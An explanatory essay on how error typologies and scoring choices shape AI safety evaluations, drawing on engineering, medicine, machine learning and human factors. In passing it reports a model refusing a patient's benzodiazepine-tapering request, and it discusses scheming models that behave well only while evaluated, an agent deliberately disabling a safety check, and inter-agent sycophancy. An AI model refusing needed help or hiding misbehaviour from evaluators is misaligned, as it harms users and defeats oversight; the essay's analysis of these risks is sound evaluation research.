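# How the choice of error typology shapes what AI safety evaluations look for

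## What an error typology is and how it enters an evaluation

An error typology is a scheme that sorts failures into kinds. Hospitals use one when they grade medication errors by the harm that followed, and AI developers use one when they test whether a language model will help with fraud, harassment or making weapons. Every safety evaluation, meaning every test of the harm an AI system might do, relies on a typology, because evaluators have to decide what counts as a failure before they can look for it. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Readers notice a benchmark's list of harm categories, but its typology also includes what is being evaluated (an answer, a model, a whole clinic) and what it is compared with, which the benchmark's makers often decide without saying so.

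Four research traditions offer error typologies relevant to AI. Machine learning researchers measure the gap between an output and a target. Human factors researchers, who study people at work with tools and procedures, classify actions. Sociologists of organisations look for failure in how institutions divide work and handle warnings, and anthropologists of AI study how people in a particular setting come to call something an error.

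### Error, failure, hazard, harm and incident

Computer engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of the error. If a booking system stores the wrong date for a patient's appointment, the stored date is an error, and the failure occurs only when the patient receives that date. Many errors never cause a failure. Under this definition, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification describes the system's function badly. In the second case, the system meets its specification but the user still gets the wrong service.

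Doctors define errors in terms of a person's actions. According to *Overview of medical errors and adverse events*, the American report *To Err Is Human* defines an error as a planned action that someone does not complete as intended, or the use of a wrong plan to reach a goal. An error need not injure a patient. Engineers and doctors both identify errors by comparing an event with a standard of correctness, which may be a specification, a plan or a rule.

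Harm is injury or loss to people, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. Safety engineers often add a condition about the system's environment. For example, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies these engineering terms to advanced AI, explains that risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

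The term "incident" causes the most trouble because authorities disagree about whether it includes near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. It classes events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses, as "AI hazards". The World Health Organization's definition for patient safety, reproduced in *Perceptions of the general public and physicians regarding open disclosure in Korea*, covers events that could have resulted in harm as well as those that did. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that repositories that start from different definitions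 may collect different events. The narrower OECD definition suits a comparison of typologies better because it separates actual harm from potential harm.

### What sorting adds

An error typology groups the events that a definition picks out. People then count the events in each group, compare the counts over time and decide which groups to work on. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, the standard study of how classifications work in practice, describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some work done. Ideally, the system would follow one consistent principle, its boxes would not overlap, and it would have a box for everything. Bowker and Star found no working system that met these conditions and doubted that any could.

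Their main case is the International Classification of Diseases, the list that health authorities use to record causes of illness and death. It mixes at least four sorting principles and includes only diseases that are statistically significant. Anything without its own category goes into a residual class such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". The French statistician Jacques Bertillon estimated that combining all the residual classes would put more than half the causes of death in Paris in 1900 under "other". The compilers instead scattered these classes among the diseases, partly to keep the figure for badly defined causes from looking too high.

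Bowker and Star write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they regard as inescapable, and as dangerous without being bad in itself. In AI evaluation, the danger is that benchmark makers can leave out a kind of failure without any record of the omission. If nobody wrote a test item for that failure, it isn't recorded even under "other", and a reader can't tell from the final score that it is missing. A doctor who fills in a death certificate, by contrast, has to enter something, so deaths that fit nowhere else collect in a class that a careful reader can find.

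### From typology to score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a social science account of how abstract concepts are measured. Evaluators start with a broad concept, such as text that demeans social groups, and narrow it to an explicit definition. From the definition they build instruments (annotation guidelines, scoring rules, procedures for combining scores), which they then apply. In the paper's example, the definition names certain groups and certain patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal, and an imagined colleague points out that the patterns leave out common slurs. Any measurement of an abstract concept keeps some of its meanings and loses others, and in a safety evaluation this loss can happen in six places.

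The earliest choice is the unit of analysis, the thing that will have failed if something goes wrong. In a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues that Gringras cites in *IatroBench* (2026), language models working alone identified medical conditions with 94.9% accuracy, while people who used the models did no better than a control group. An evaluator who tests only the model finds almost nothing wrong. Testing people together with the model shows that its help did not improve their results, because something is lost between the correct answer and the person's use of it. Some evaluations do not specify the unit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered the model's weights, the agent software around them, or the whole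 deployment with its people and rules.

Whether an output counts as an error also depends on the standard of correctness. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) illustrates this with a face recognition system that classifies people by gender. Suppose the training pictures contain only men with masculine features and women with feminine ones, and the system is then shown a man with feminine features. Labelling him female is an error if the standard is his actual gender, and labelling him male is an error if the standard is what the training pictures support. The paper also describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its labels could be correct even though snow is not a valid basis for telling the animals apart, and an evaluator who checked only the labels would record no error.

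An evaluation's list of error categories determines which harms it counts. Gringras, a physician, argues that safety benchmarks look for harmful things a model says and overlook harm from what it leaves out. In one of his test cases, a patient has ten days of a sedative left, no doctor willing to prescribe more, and a real danger of seizures from stopping suddenly. The patient asks for a schedule for cutting down. Anthropic's model Claude Opus refused to give one in all five graded answers, though it warned of the danger and suggested places to seek a prescription. It did give a schedule when the question came from a psychiatrist. An evaluation that lists only harmful statements as errors would find none in these refusals. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), another medical benchmark, counts both kinds of harm. It classes recommending an inappropriate action as a harm of commission and failing to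 recommend an appropriate one as a harm of omission. Neither benchmark measures how often these harms occur in ordinary medical practice. Gringras chose cases that set caution against clinical need, and *First, do NOHARM* warns against reading its rates as real-world ones.

Evaluators then write test items, and each category tests only what its items cover. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, examined five benchmarks whose makers all took their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. HarmEval's makers filtered their prompts with a toxicity classifier, which favours offensive wording and so may exclude politely worded requests for something dangerous. The makers of two others looked for requests with specific answers. Gringras dropped candidate cases that only one model failed in his pilot runs, which makes the set less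 idiosyncratic but also removes failures peculiar to a single model. Two benchmarks can therefore share a category name and test different things. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

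The scoring rule can affect results more than the test items do. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected answers from 13 openly available models and scored the same answers with the procedures of all five benchmarks. For the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any reply as a failure, while the strictest scorer counts a reply as a failure only if it contains specific harmful detail. Across the whole study, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts did, though they call that comparison suggestive because they tested so few models.

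A better judge does not correct for a flawed scoring rule. Gringras had a language model use a short rubric to grade answers for harmful omissions, and it gave a score of zero to 477 of the 551 answers that a fuller protocol, written by a physician, had marked as harmful. Two physicians who applied the same rubric agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras attributes the missed harms to the rubric, which gives a refusal that points the user to usable help at most 1 out of 4. A pass-or-fail rule does not record severity at all, and such a rule is the main or only measure in 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026).

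Combining errors into one score sets how much each kind of harm counts. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 100 items on copyright and 25 on harassment in the version that *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits. An average over its 398 items therefore gives copyright four times the weight of harassment, whether or not anyone thinks it is four times as important. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) gives each answer the grade of its worst fault, because its severity grades, from 0 to 5, are only ranks. Under a sum, five grade 1 faults would equal one instruction to stop taking insulin, which is a grade 5. Taking the maximum separates the two but hides the number of faults in an answer, which the evaluation reports separately.

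### One clinic, four counts

An invented example shows how much the choices can change a result. A clinic books appointments with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps. The agent makes 1,000 bookings, and 30 of them don't match the recorded requests.

An evaluator who judges outputs compares each booking with its request and reports an error rate of 3%, which counts all 30 bookings equally. The rate takes little work to obtain, and the clinic can use it to compare this agent with a rival.

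Someone who reads the log of the agent's actions can sort the same 30 errors by type. Eighteen are slips, in which the agent had the right plan but carried it out wrongly, and each came after an interruption. Nine are mistakes, in which the agent carried out a wrong plan as intended, and they come from a wrong rule about opening hours. In the other three, the agent skipped a confirmation. The error rate is still 3%, but the clinic now knows that correcting one rule will remove the nine mistakes and none of the slips. The skipped confirmations are harder to classify because the bookings alone don't show whether the agent lost track of a step, which would make them lapses, or left it out deliberately, which would make them violations.

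The results change again when the unit is the whole clinic, because staff caught 24 of the 30 errors before they reached patients. The other 6, 0.6% of all bookings, fell on days when the checking desk was unstaffed. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the 24 are errors that never became failures of the clinic's service. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of emergency care for children, would class them as near misses, and would class any of the 6 that caused no injury as no-harm incidents. If none of the six patients suffered harm, the clinic could truthfully report 30 errors, 6 failures and, on the OECD's definition, no incidents. The unstaffed desk is a latent condition, a staffing weakness that goes unnoticed until it contributes to an accident, and an evaluation of the agent would not include it.

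Patients would count 80 bookings as wrong, or 8%. These include 50 that match the record exactly but that patients cannot keep, because they can come only when a carer is free and the form has no field for a carer's hours. The output count treats these 50 as part of its 970 successes, and staff who check bookings against the record would pass them too. They are failures of the specification, and the only way to find them is to ask the patients. Adding a field for carers' hours could raise the error rate by output, because the agent would have one more thing to get wrong, even as fewer patients receive appointments they cannot use.

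Each count takes its unit of analysis and its standard of correctness from one of the four traditions.

| Tradition | Unit of analysis | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | An output, or the model that produced it | The target answer or label |
| Human factors | A person or agent with a tool, carrying out a task | The plan and its goal, under the conditions of the work |
| Sociology of organisations | An organisation, with its staff, rules and technology | Safe service from the organisation as a whole |
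| Anthropology of AI | A practice in a particular setting | What the people concerned judge to be right |

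## The machine-learning view: error as a gap between output and target

In machine learning, an error is a difference between a model's output and a target that someone fixed in advance. The target may be the right answer to an exam question, the label on a picture, or a set of tests a program must pass. Developers measure the gap with a loss function, a formula whose value is lowest for a perfect output and rises as outputs get worse.

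Two evaluators who disagree about what matters in AI safety will still get the same error count if they use the same outputs and targets, so they can compare two models, or one model before and after a change. Developers can also use the gap between output and target to train a model. The training procedure works out whether a small increase in each parameter, one of the internal numbers that determine the model's output, would widen or narrow the gap, then moves the parameter in the direction that narrows it. An accident investigation may explain a failure far better than a loss function can, but nobody can run millions of investigations and improve the system slightly after each.

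### False positives and false negatives

When the target is a yes or a no, a model can make two kinds of error. Suppose a company uses a filter to screen 1,000 requests to its chatbot, and 50 of them are dangerous. The filter blocks 40 of the dangerous requests and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The 95 harmless requests it blocked are false positives, and the 10 dangerous requests it let through are false negatives.

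The filter classifies 895 of the 1,000 requests correctly, or 89.5%. A filter that blocked nothing would classify 95% correctly, which is why developers report the two kinds of error separately. This filter misses 20% of dangerous requests and blocks 10% of harmless ones, but 70% of the requests it blocks are harmless because harmless requests are so much more common.

Most filters give each request a score and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Where to set it depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the labels don't record. The choice of test items matters too. HarmBench has no harmless requests, so no false positive can occur on it, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The refusals that Gringras counted as harmful in *IatroBench* are false positives.

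### Bias and variance

A model that attempts the same question several times may make the same error each time or a different one. Bias is the part of the error that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. For numerical answers, the two add up to the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − y)² + E[(f − E[f])²]

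Here y is the target, f is the model's answer on one attempt, and E[ ] means the average over attempts. If the targets are noisy, the right-hand side has a third term for the noise.

Suppose the target is 10 and three models each answer four times. Every answer is off by 2, so each model has a mean squared error of 4.

| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
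| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8, 8, 8, 12 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A developer who sees only the total error can't tell these models apart, but they need different repairs. Averaging the answers of the model that alternates between 8 and 12 gives 10. Averaging doesn't help the model that always answers 8, but adding 2 to each answer would remove its errors.

Bias depends on the target, but variance doesn't, because it compares a model's answers only with each other. If the right answer turns out to be 8, the steady model's error falls from 4 to 0. The alternating model's error rises to 8, half from bias and half from variance, which is still 4.

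### *The Hot Mess of AI*

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this decomposition into an error typology for AI safety. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about misalignment, in which a capable system consistently pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. The paper, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, treats this as failure dominated by bias. It contrasts it with failure dominated by variance, in which the system does something different each time and serves no particular goal. (Whether inconsistent failures should also count as misalignment is a separate dispute.)

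Its main measure is error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance summed over all questions ÷ error summed over all questions

A score of 0 means that every error repeats, and a score of 1 means that none of the error is systematic. The three models in the table would score 0, 1 and 0.75. Because the score is a proportion, a model can make fewer errors than another and still have higher error-incoherence.

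Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and asked it each question at least 30 times. For exam questions, they tried ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, three times each.

Most of the targets were multiple-choice answers, which have no numerical distance from each other. The main results therefore use cross-entropy, the loss that developers use to train language models, which grows as the model gives the correct option a lower probability. Bias and variance are then defined using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Bias is the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average distribution, and variance is the average divergence between that average distribution and the individual attempts. The average distribution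 is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The results looked similar with the Brier score, which applies squared error to probabilities.

Hägele and colleagues also examined right-or-wrong error, but they could not calculate error-incoherence from it. When a model's usual answer is wrong, a different answer is sometimes right, so variance can reduce the error instead of adding to it. All the calculations assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes.

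The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They were current when the experiments ran in summer 2025, but newer models have since replaced them. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In SWE-bench, agents repair faults in real software, and the repairs are checked with unit tests (small automatic checks). A fourth set of tasks covered safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. For some of these questions, Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options and measured how much the free-text answers varied. They could not measure bias there because the questions had no target.

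The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that errors were more incoherent on questions with longer average reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. This held across the models and tasks they tested. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To control for it, they divided the attempts at each question into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. The longer half was much more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. Errors on SWE-bench were similarly more incoherent when agents took more actions. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

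Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Gemma3 and Llama3 mostly followed the same pattern, although Llama3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

Two other experiments pointed more clearly towards incoherence. In one, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. The other was a survey of 15 people. Four listed AI models, animals, well-known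 people and institutions, five ranked these by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and its sample was very small.

Averaging answers reduced incoherence, as expected mathematically. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

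Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They infer that researchers should worry relatively more about developers training models to pursue badly chosen goals.

### Does the measure capture incoherence?

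Critics objected first to the definition. In ordinary language, an incoherent agent has conflicting aims or no stable aim, whereas error-incoherence describes only how errors vary between attempts. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, while an excellent model whose few remaining errors are scattered scores close to 1 and could still be dangerous. Bias can also come from a lack of ability. The smallest models in the optimiser experiment missed the target because they could not follow the path, which does not suggest that they were heading for a different target. The critics also thought the paper gave too much weight to cases where incoherence rose with model size. For Gemma3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

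The formula for SWE-bench supports the complaint about the definition. For a single unit test, error-incoherence equals the share of runs in which the model's code passes. A test that the code fails in 27 of 30 runs scores 0.1, and one it fails only once scores 0.97. The formula therefore makes rare failures incoherent by definition. If an agent behaved well in 29 runs and deliberately disabled a safety check in the thirtieth, nearly all of the measured error would be variance.

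Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that it studies what errors look like when they occur, which is a separate question from how many there are. AI companies work hard to reduce total error, but they don't try to change how it divides into bias and variance. On this account, a system that schemed against its developers would keep producing a particular unwanted outcome, which would appear as bias. A model with mostly variable errors would be safer, because a wrong goal in one run would be less likely to carry over to the next. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the relationship with model size is complicated and considered the result on task length much more robust. He also conceded that an accompanying blog post had been careless, and the team revised it.

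The point about scheming holds for a system that schemes in most of the runs an evaluator measures, but not for one that behaves well during the evaluation, because that system would show no bias until it was too late to measure it. The decomposition is useful for checking whether a failure repeats under test, but it can't identify the cause.

Another critic accepted the correlation with longer reasoning but questioned what it shows about the models. For many exam questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long enough one can lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then be more scattered whichever model wrote them, and splitting the attempts at each question in half would not remove the effect. The equal accuracy of the two halves doesn't rule this out either. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

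The paper's own experiment with reasoning budgets comes closest to directly testing whether longer reasoning itself makes errors inconsistent. Raising the budget, a setting that tells a model to reason for longer, reduced incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning were the cause, incoherence should have increased. A more likely explanation is that models reason for longer on attempts where their uncertainty is high, and that uncertain models give varied answers. But a larger budget may also change how carefully a model checks its work, so the experiment isn't conclusive.

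### Typologies built from agents' transcripts

Bias and variance describe how errors are distributed over many attempts, but not what went wrong in any one of them. For that, developers read transcripts (also called traces), which record an agent's messages, tool calls and their results. Researchers developed many recent error typologies by reading transcripts of failed attempts. They still identify failures by comparing the output with the target, then use the categories to describe how each attempt failed.

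In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language models divide a task among themselves. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers start without fixed categories, describe what they find, and merge or split the descriptions until new material adds nothing. Six expert annotators took part, and the work began with 150 transcripts. The resulting typology has 14 failure modes in three groups. Failures of system design include an agent that repeats a step for no reason. Failures of coordination, which the paper calls "inter-agent misalignment", include an agent that ignores what another has told it. This term is unrelated to misalignment between an AI system and its developers. In failures of verification, the agents stop too early or approve a wrong result.

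A typology is of little use if two people apply it differently, so annotators label some transcripts independently and compare the results. Raw agreement can mislead when a label is rare. If two annotators each apply a label to a random 10% of transcripts, they will agree on 82% of them by chance, mostly by both leaving the label off. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

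A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the example, observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of 0.44. Correcting for chance can also reverse a ranking. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, annotators agreed in 97.7% of runs on whether one agent had completed its tasks and in 98.6% of runs for another, but the kappas were 0.88 for the first agent and 0.86 for the second.

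Cemri and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.88 after three rounds of five transcripts each, refining the definitions as they went. Annotators who have discussed difficult cases together usually agree more than strangers who have only the written definitions. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) reported a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4 in their pilot, before they clarified the boundaries between categories. A second annotator, trained on separate material, then reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the kind of label.

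Other studies check their labels in ways that yield no kappa. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators discussed uncertain transcripts until they all agreed, which gives no figure for how often they first disagreed. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), reviewers went through 63 labelled transcripts and changed 5.63% of the steps in software tasks and 5.31% in research tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable with a kappa because most steps contain no error, so a reviewer can leave nearly all of them unchanged and still disagree about many of the errors.

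*TRAIL* contains 148 transcripts of agents searching the web or repairing software. Annotators found 841 errors in them, an average of 5.7 per transcript, and sorted them into errors of reasoning, of planning and coordination, and of system execution. In almost 42% of the errors, the agent used the wrong format or did not follow an instruction. Failures of outside services and other execution errors were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that they can be catastrophic because agents often can't recover from them. About 44% of output errors, the group that includes formatting errors, had little impact. Counting every error equally would therefore direct most attention to output errors, even though many of them are among the least important.

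These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' choice of agents and tasks. Deshpande and colleagues gave the software agent extra instructions, such as limits on the length of its output, partly to provoke errors, and some of the recorded failures to follow instructions are breaches of those limits. Several of Cemri and colleagues' coordination failures can occur only when agents talk to each other, as *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out. That study applied the same 14 modes to newer agents and found 87.5% exact agreement on the main cause of failure, so the categories still apply to newer systems. But a developer who borrows a typology may still miss the failures that matter in their own project. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early typology that left out the failures that dominated the project's own transcripts, even though published typologies covered related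 ones.

The number of transcripts also limits what researchers can find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) took random samples from 3,211 failed runs to see how quickly its categories appeared. Samples of 50 contained all the broad categories and about 81% of the 26 detailed ones, but finding 99% of the detailed categories took 2,000 transcripts. Sycophancy, in which an agent agrees with another to please it, was among the slowest to appear. Fifty transcripts may be enough for everyday debugging, but safety evaluators are often looking for rare failures with serious consequences, and a typology built from 150 transcripts could easily lack a category for them.

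### Which step was the error?

A failed run may contain several errors, and annotators have to decide which of them mattered. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for the decisive error, the one whose consequences best explain the failure. They criticise an earlier dataset for usually marking the first mistake, which may not have affected the outcome because capable agents often notice and repair early mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* marks both the step that caused the failure and the step at which the agent first recognised it, so that researchers can measure the delay. The *Fine-MFA* typology (2026) records where an error began, how it happened, the evidence for it and how it spread to later steps. Its annotators distinguish between misreading a value and reading it correctly but assigning it to the wrong item, even though both errors could lead to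 the same final answer.

An error labelled in a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' typology to successful runs as well as failed ones. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, needless repetition of steps appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. A typology built only from failed runs can't show how often the same errors occur in successful ones.

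Labelling and checking a single transcript took almost two hours in *TRAIL*, so researchers would like language models to do the work. In 2025, the best model Deshpande and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the type and the location of errors with 11% accuracy. Bi and colleagues reported 18% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on different data. When they first converted each transcript into a structured graph and had models check it for specific kinds of failure, accuracy on their own dataset ranged from 28% to 54%. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest current models can probably do better. On the failure labels in *ATBench* (2026), the best model reached 16.5%, while people matched the final labels 60% to 72% of the time.

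Models do much better when they don't have to find the exact step. Cemri and colleagues' automatic annotator reached a kappa of 0.77 with human experts, and they used it to extend their dataset to 1,642 transcripts. Even so, *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models given identical outputs and definitions could disagree about why a system had failed. Human experts also disagree about some categories. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which studies agents that carry out scientific research, three experts agreed more readily when a failure left physical evidence, such as code that contradicted the written report, than when they had to judge whether an agent had thought deeply enough. Categories based on physical evidence are easier to defend in print, which gives researchers a reason to prefer them whether or not they matter more.

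### Harm without a gap

An output that meets its target has no error, whatever else it does. An agent's repair to a program may pass every unit test and also copy customers' records to a public folder. If no test checks for the copying, the repair's error on SWE-bench is 0. The bookings that the invented clinic's patients could not keep also had no error in this sense.

Sometimes the target itself is wrong. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear answers, but worry that it would dominate where objectives are poorly specified, because more capable models would fit the wrong objective more closely. Measuring the second gap requires someone to state what the developers intended,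 in addition to recording outputs and targets. Someone also has to ask whether the developers intended the right thing.

Researchers in this tradition have a good answer to both problems because they can make a known harm a new target. Once somebody has noticed the copied records, a developer can write a test for copying, count how often it happens and train the model to stop. This works only for harms that somebody has already noticed, and a falling error rate gives nobody a reason to look for others.

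Causes outside the transcript are harder to convert into targets. Li and colleagues collected 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share software and report faults, and attributed 47.5% of them to conditions outside the agent, such as a service that had stopped working. Failures of external tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but only 2.8% of those in the research literature. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types that have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' typology, although that typology distinguishes more finely between coordination failures. These percentages show that a typology's source material affects which causes it includes, but they don't show how often each failure occurs in use, because programmers report the faults they can see and want fixed.

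Researchers sometimes remove such causes on purpose. The annotators in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded runs that had failed only because a service timed out. That is reasonable in a test of how well a method finds agents' mistakes, but a hospital that relied on such an agent would still have to deal with the timeout.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can also arise from interactions between controllers that all work as designed, so checking each component is no substitute for checking the whole system. Developers can record more services and messages in the transcript, which would help with some of these interactions. It would not help the clinic much, because the agent's transcript would look the same whether or not anyone was at the checking desk.

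## The human-factors view: error as action under working conditions

Human factors researchers treat an error as something a person did under particular conditions. They look at the person's plan and goal, and also at the displays, workload, interruptions and rules that surrounded the action. They would routinely count the clinic's unstaffed checking desk as evidence. Much of their work concerns pilots, hospital staff and control-room operators, but researchers now apply the same ideas to AI agents and the people who use them.

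### Slips

A slip is an action that a person performs without intending it. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from Norman's own collection. One person tossed a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. Another, who had recently been playing cards, counted photocopied pages up to ten and continued with "Jack, Queen, King".

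Norman explained slips in terms of schemas, organised bodies of knowledge that control practised actions. A driver who sets out for home activates one large schema, which activates smaller ones for steering, braking and turning. Each smaller schema runs when the right conditions occur, so the driver can talk to a passenger at the same time.

An error can begin with the intention, if the person misjudges the situation. In a mode error, someone does the right thing for a state that the device isn't in. In one experimental text editor, a person who typed "edit" in command mode, thinking it was text mode, destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of recovering it. The wrong schema can also become active, or the right one can fade. In a capture error, a familiar habit takes over from a similar action, as when someone goes to the bedroom to change for dinner and ends up in bed. A driver who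 means to buy fish on the way home may lose the intention before reaching the turn. An active schema can also run at the wrong moment. Norman answered a stranger's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" because he was counting his steps on a morning run.

People detect slips by comparing what happened with what they intended. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong actions, because often nothing happens to prompt the comparison. Norman left poor decisions and badly chosen goals out of the typology, since a person who carries out a bad plan perfectly has not made a slip.

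### Mistakes, lapses and violations

Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, provided a way to include bad plans in the analysis of error. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to work out a goal, reason from a mental model of the system and compare possible plans.

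Rasmussen's main illustration is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew were trying to work out which of several procedures to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening. The crew were looking for a rule when they needed to reason about the physical state of the reactor.

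Different errors are typical of each level. Lecture slides by Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, list misclassified situations, wrong rules and misremembered rules at the rule-based level, and incomplete or incorrect knowledge at the knowledge-based level. The psychologist James Reason built the most widely used typology of human error on these levels. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) summarises Reason's slips as failures of attention by people who know how to do the task, and his mistakes as the result of a misapplied rule, an inadequate plan or missing knowledge. Reason also had separate categories for lapses and for violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule, whether or not the person means any harm.

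The table applies these kinds of error to an invented nurse who is giving a patient medicine.

| Kind of error | What the nurse does | A likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Picks up the wrong one of two similar bottles | Make the bottles look different |
| Lapse | Forgets a dose after an interruption | Add a reminder |
| Rule-based mistake | Uses the adult dosing rule for a child | Correct or clarify the rule |
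| Knowledge-based mistake | Misjudges how two unfamiliar drugs interact | Provide training or a pharmacist's advice |
| Violation | Skips the second signature because the ward is busy | Change the rule or the staffing |

As with the clinic's booking errors, a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. For example, more training won't help a nurse who already knows which bottle to use.

### Active failures and latent conditions

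Reason's typology also covers what happened before the nurse acted. An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the patient, aircraft or plant, and its effects usually appear quickly. A latent condition, such as a decision to buy two drugs in matching bottles, may do no harm for years.

Accident investigators turned this distinction into a working tool, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Wiegmann and Shappell write in *Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* that the system is based on Reason's model and that the US military first developed and tested it. HFACS was meant to address a weakness in accident reporting. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) report in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* that investigators had implicated human error in 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents, but most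 reporting systems were not based on a theory of error, so their databases gave little help in choosing a remedy.

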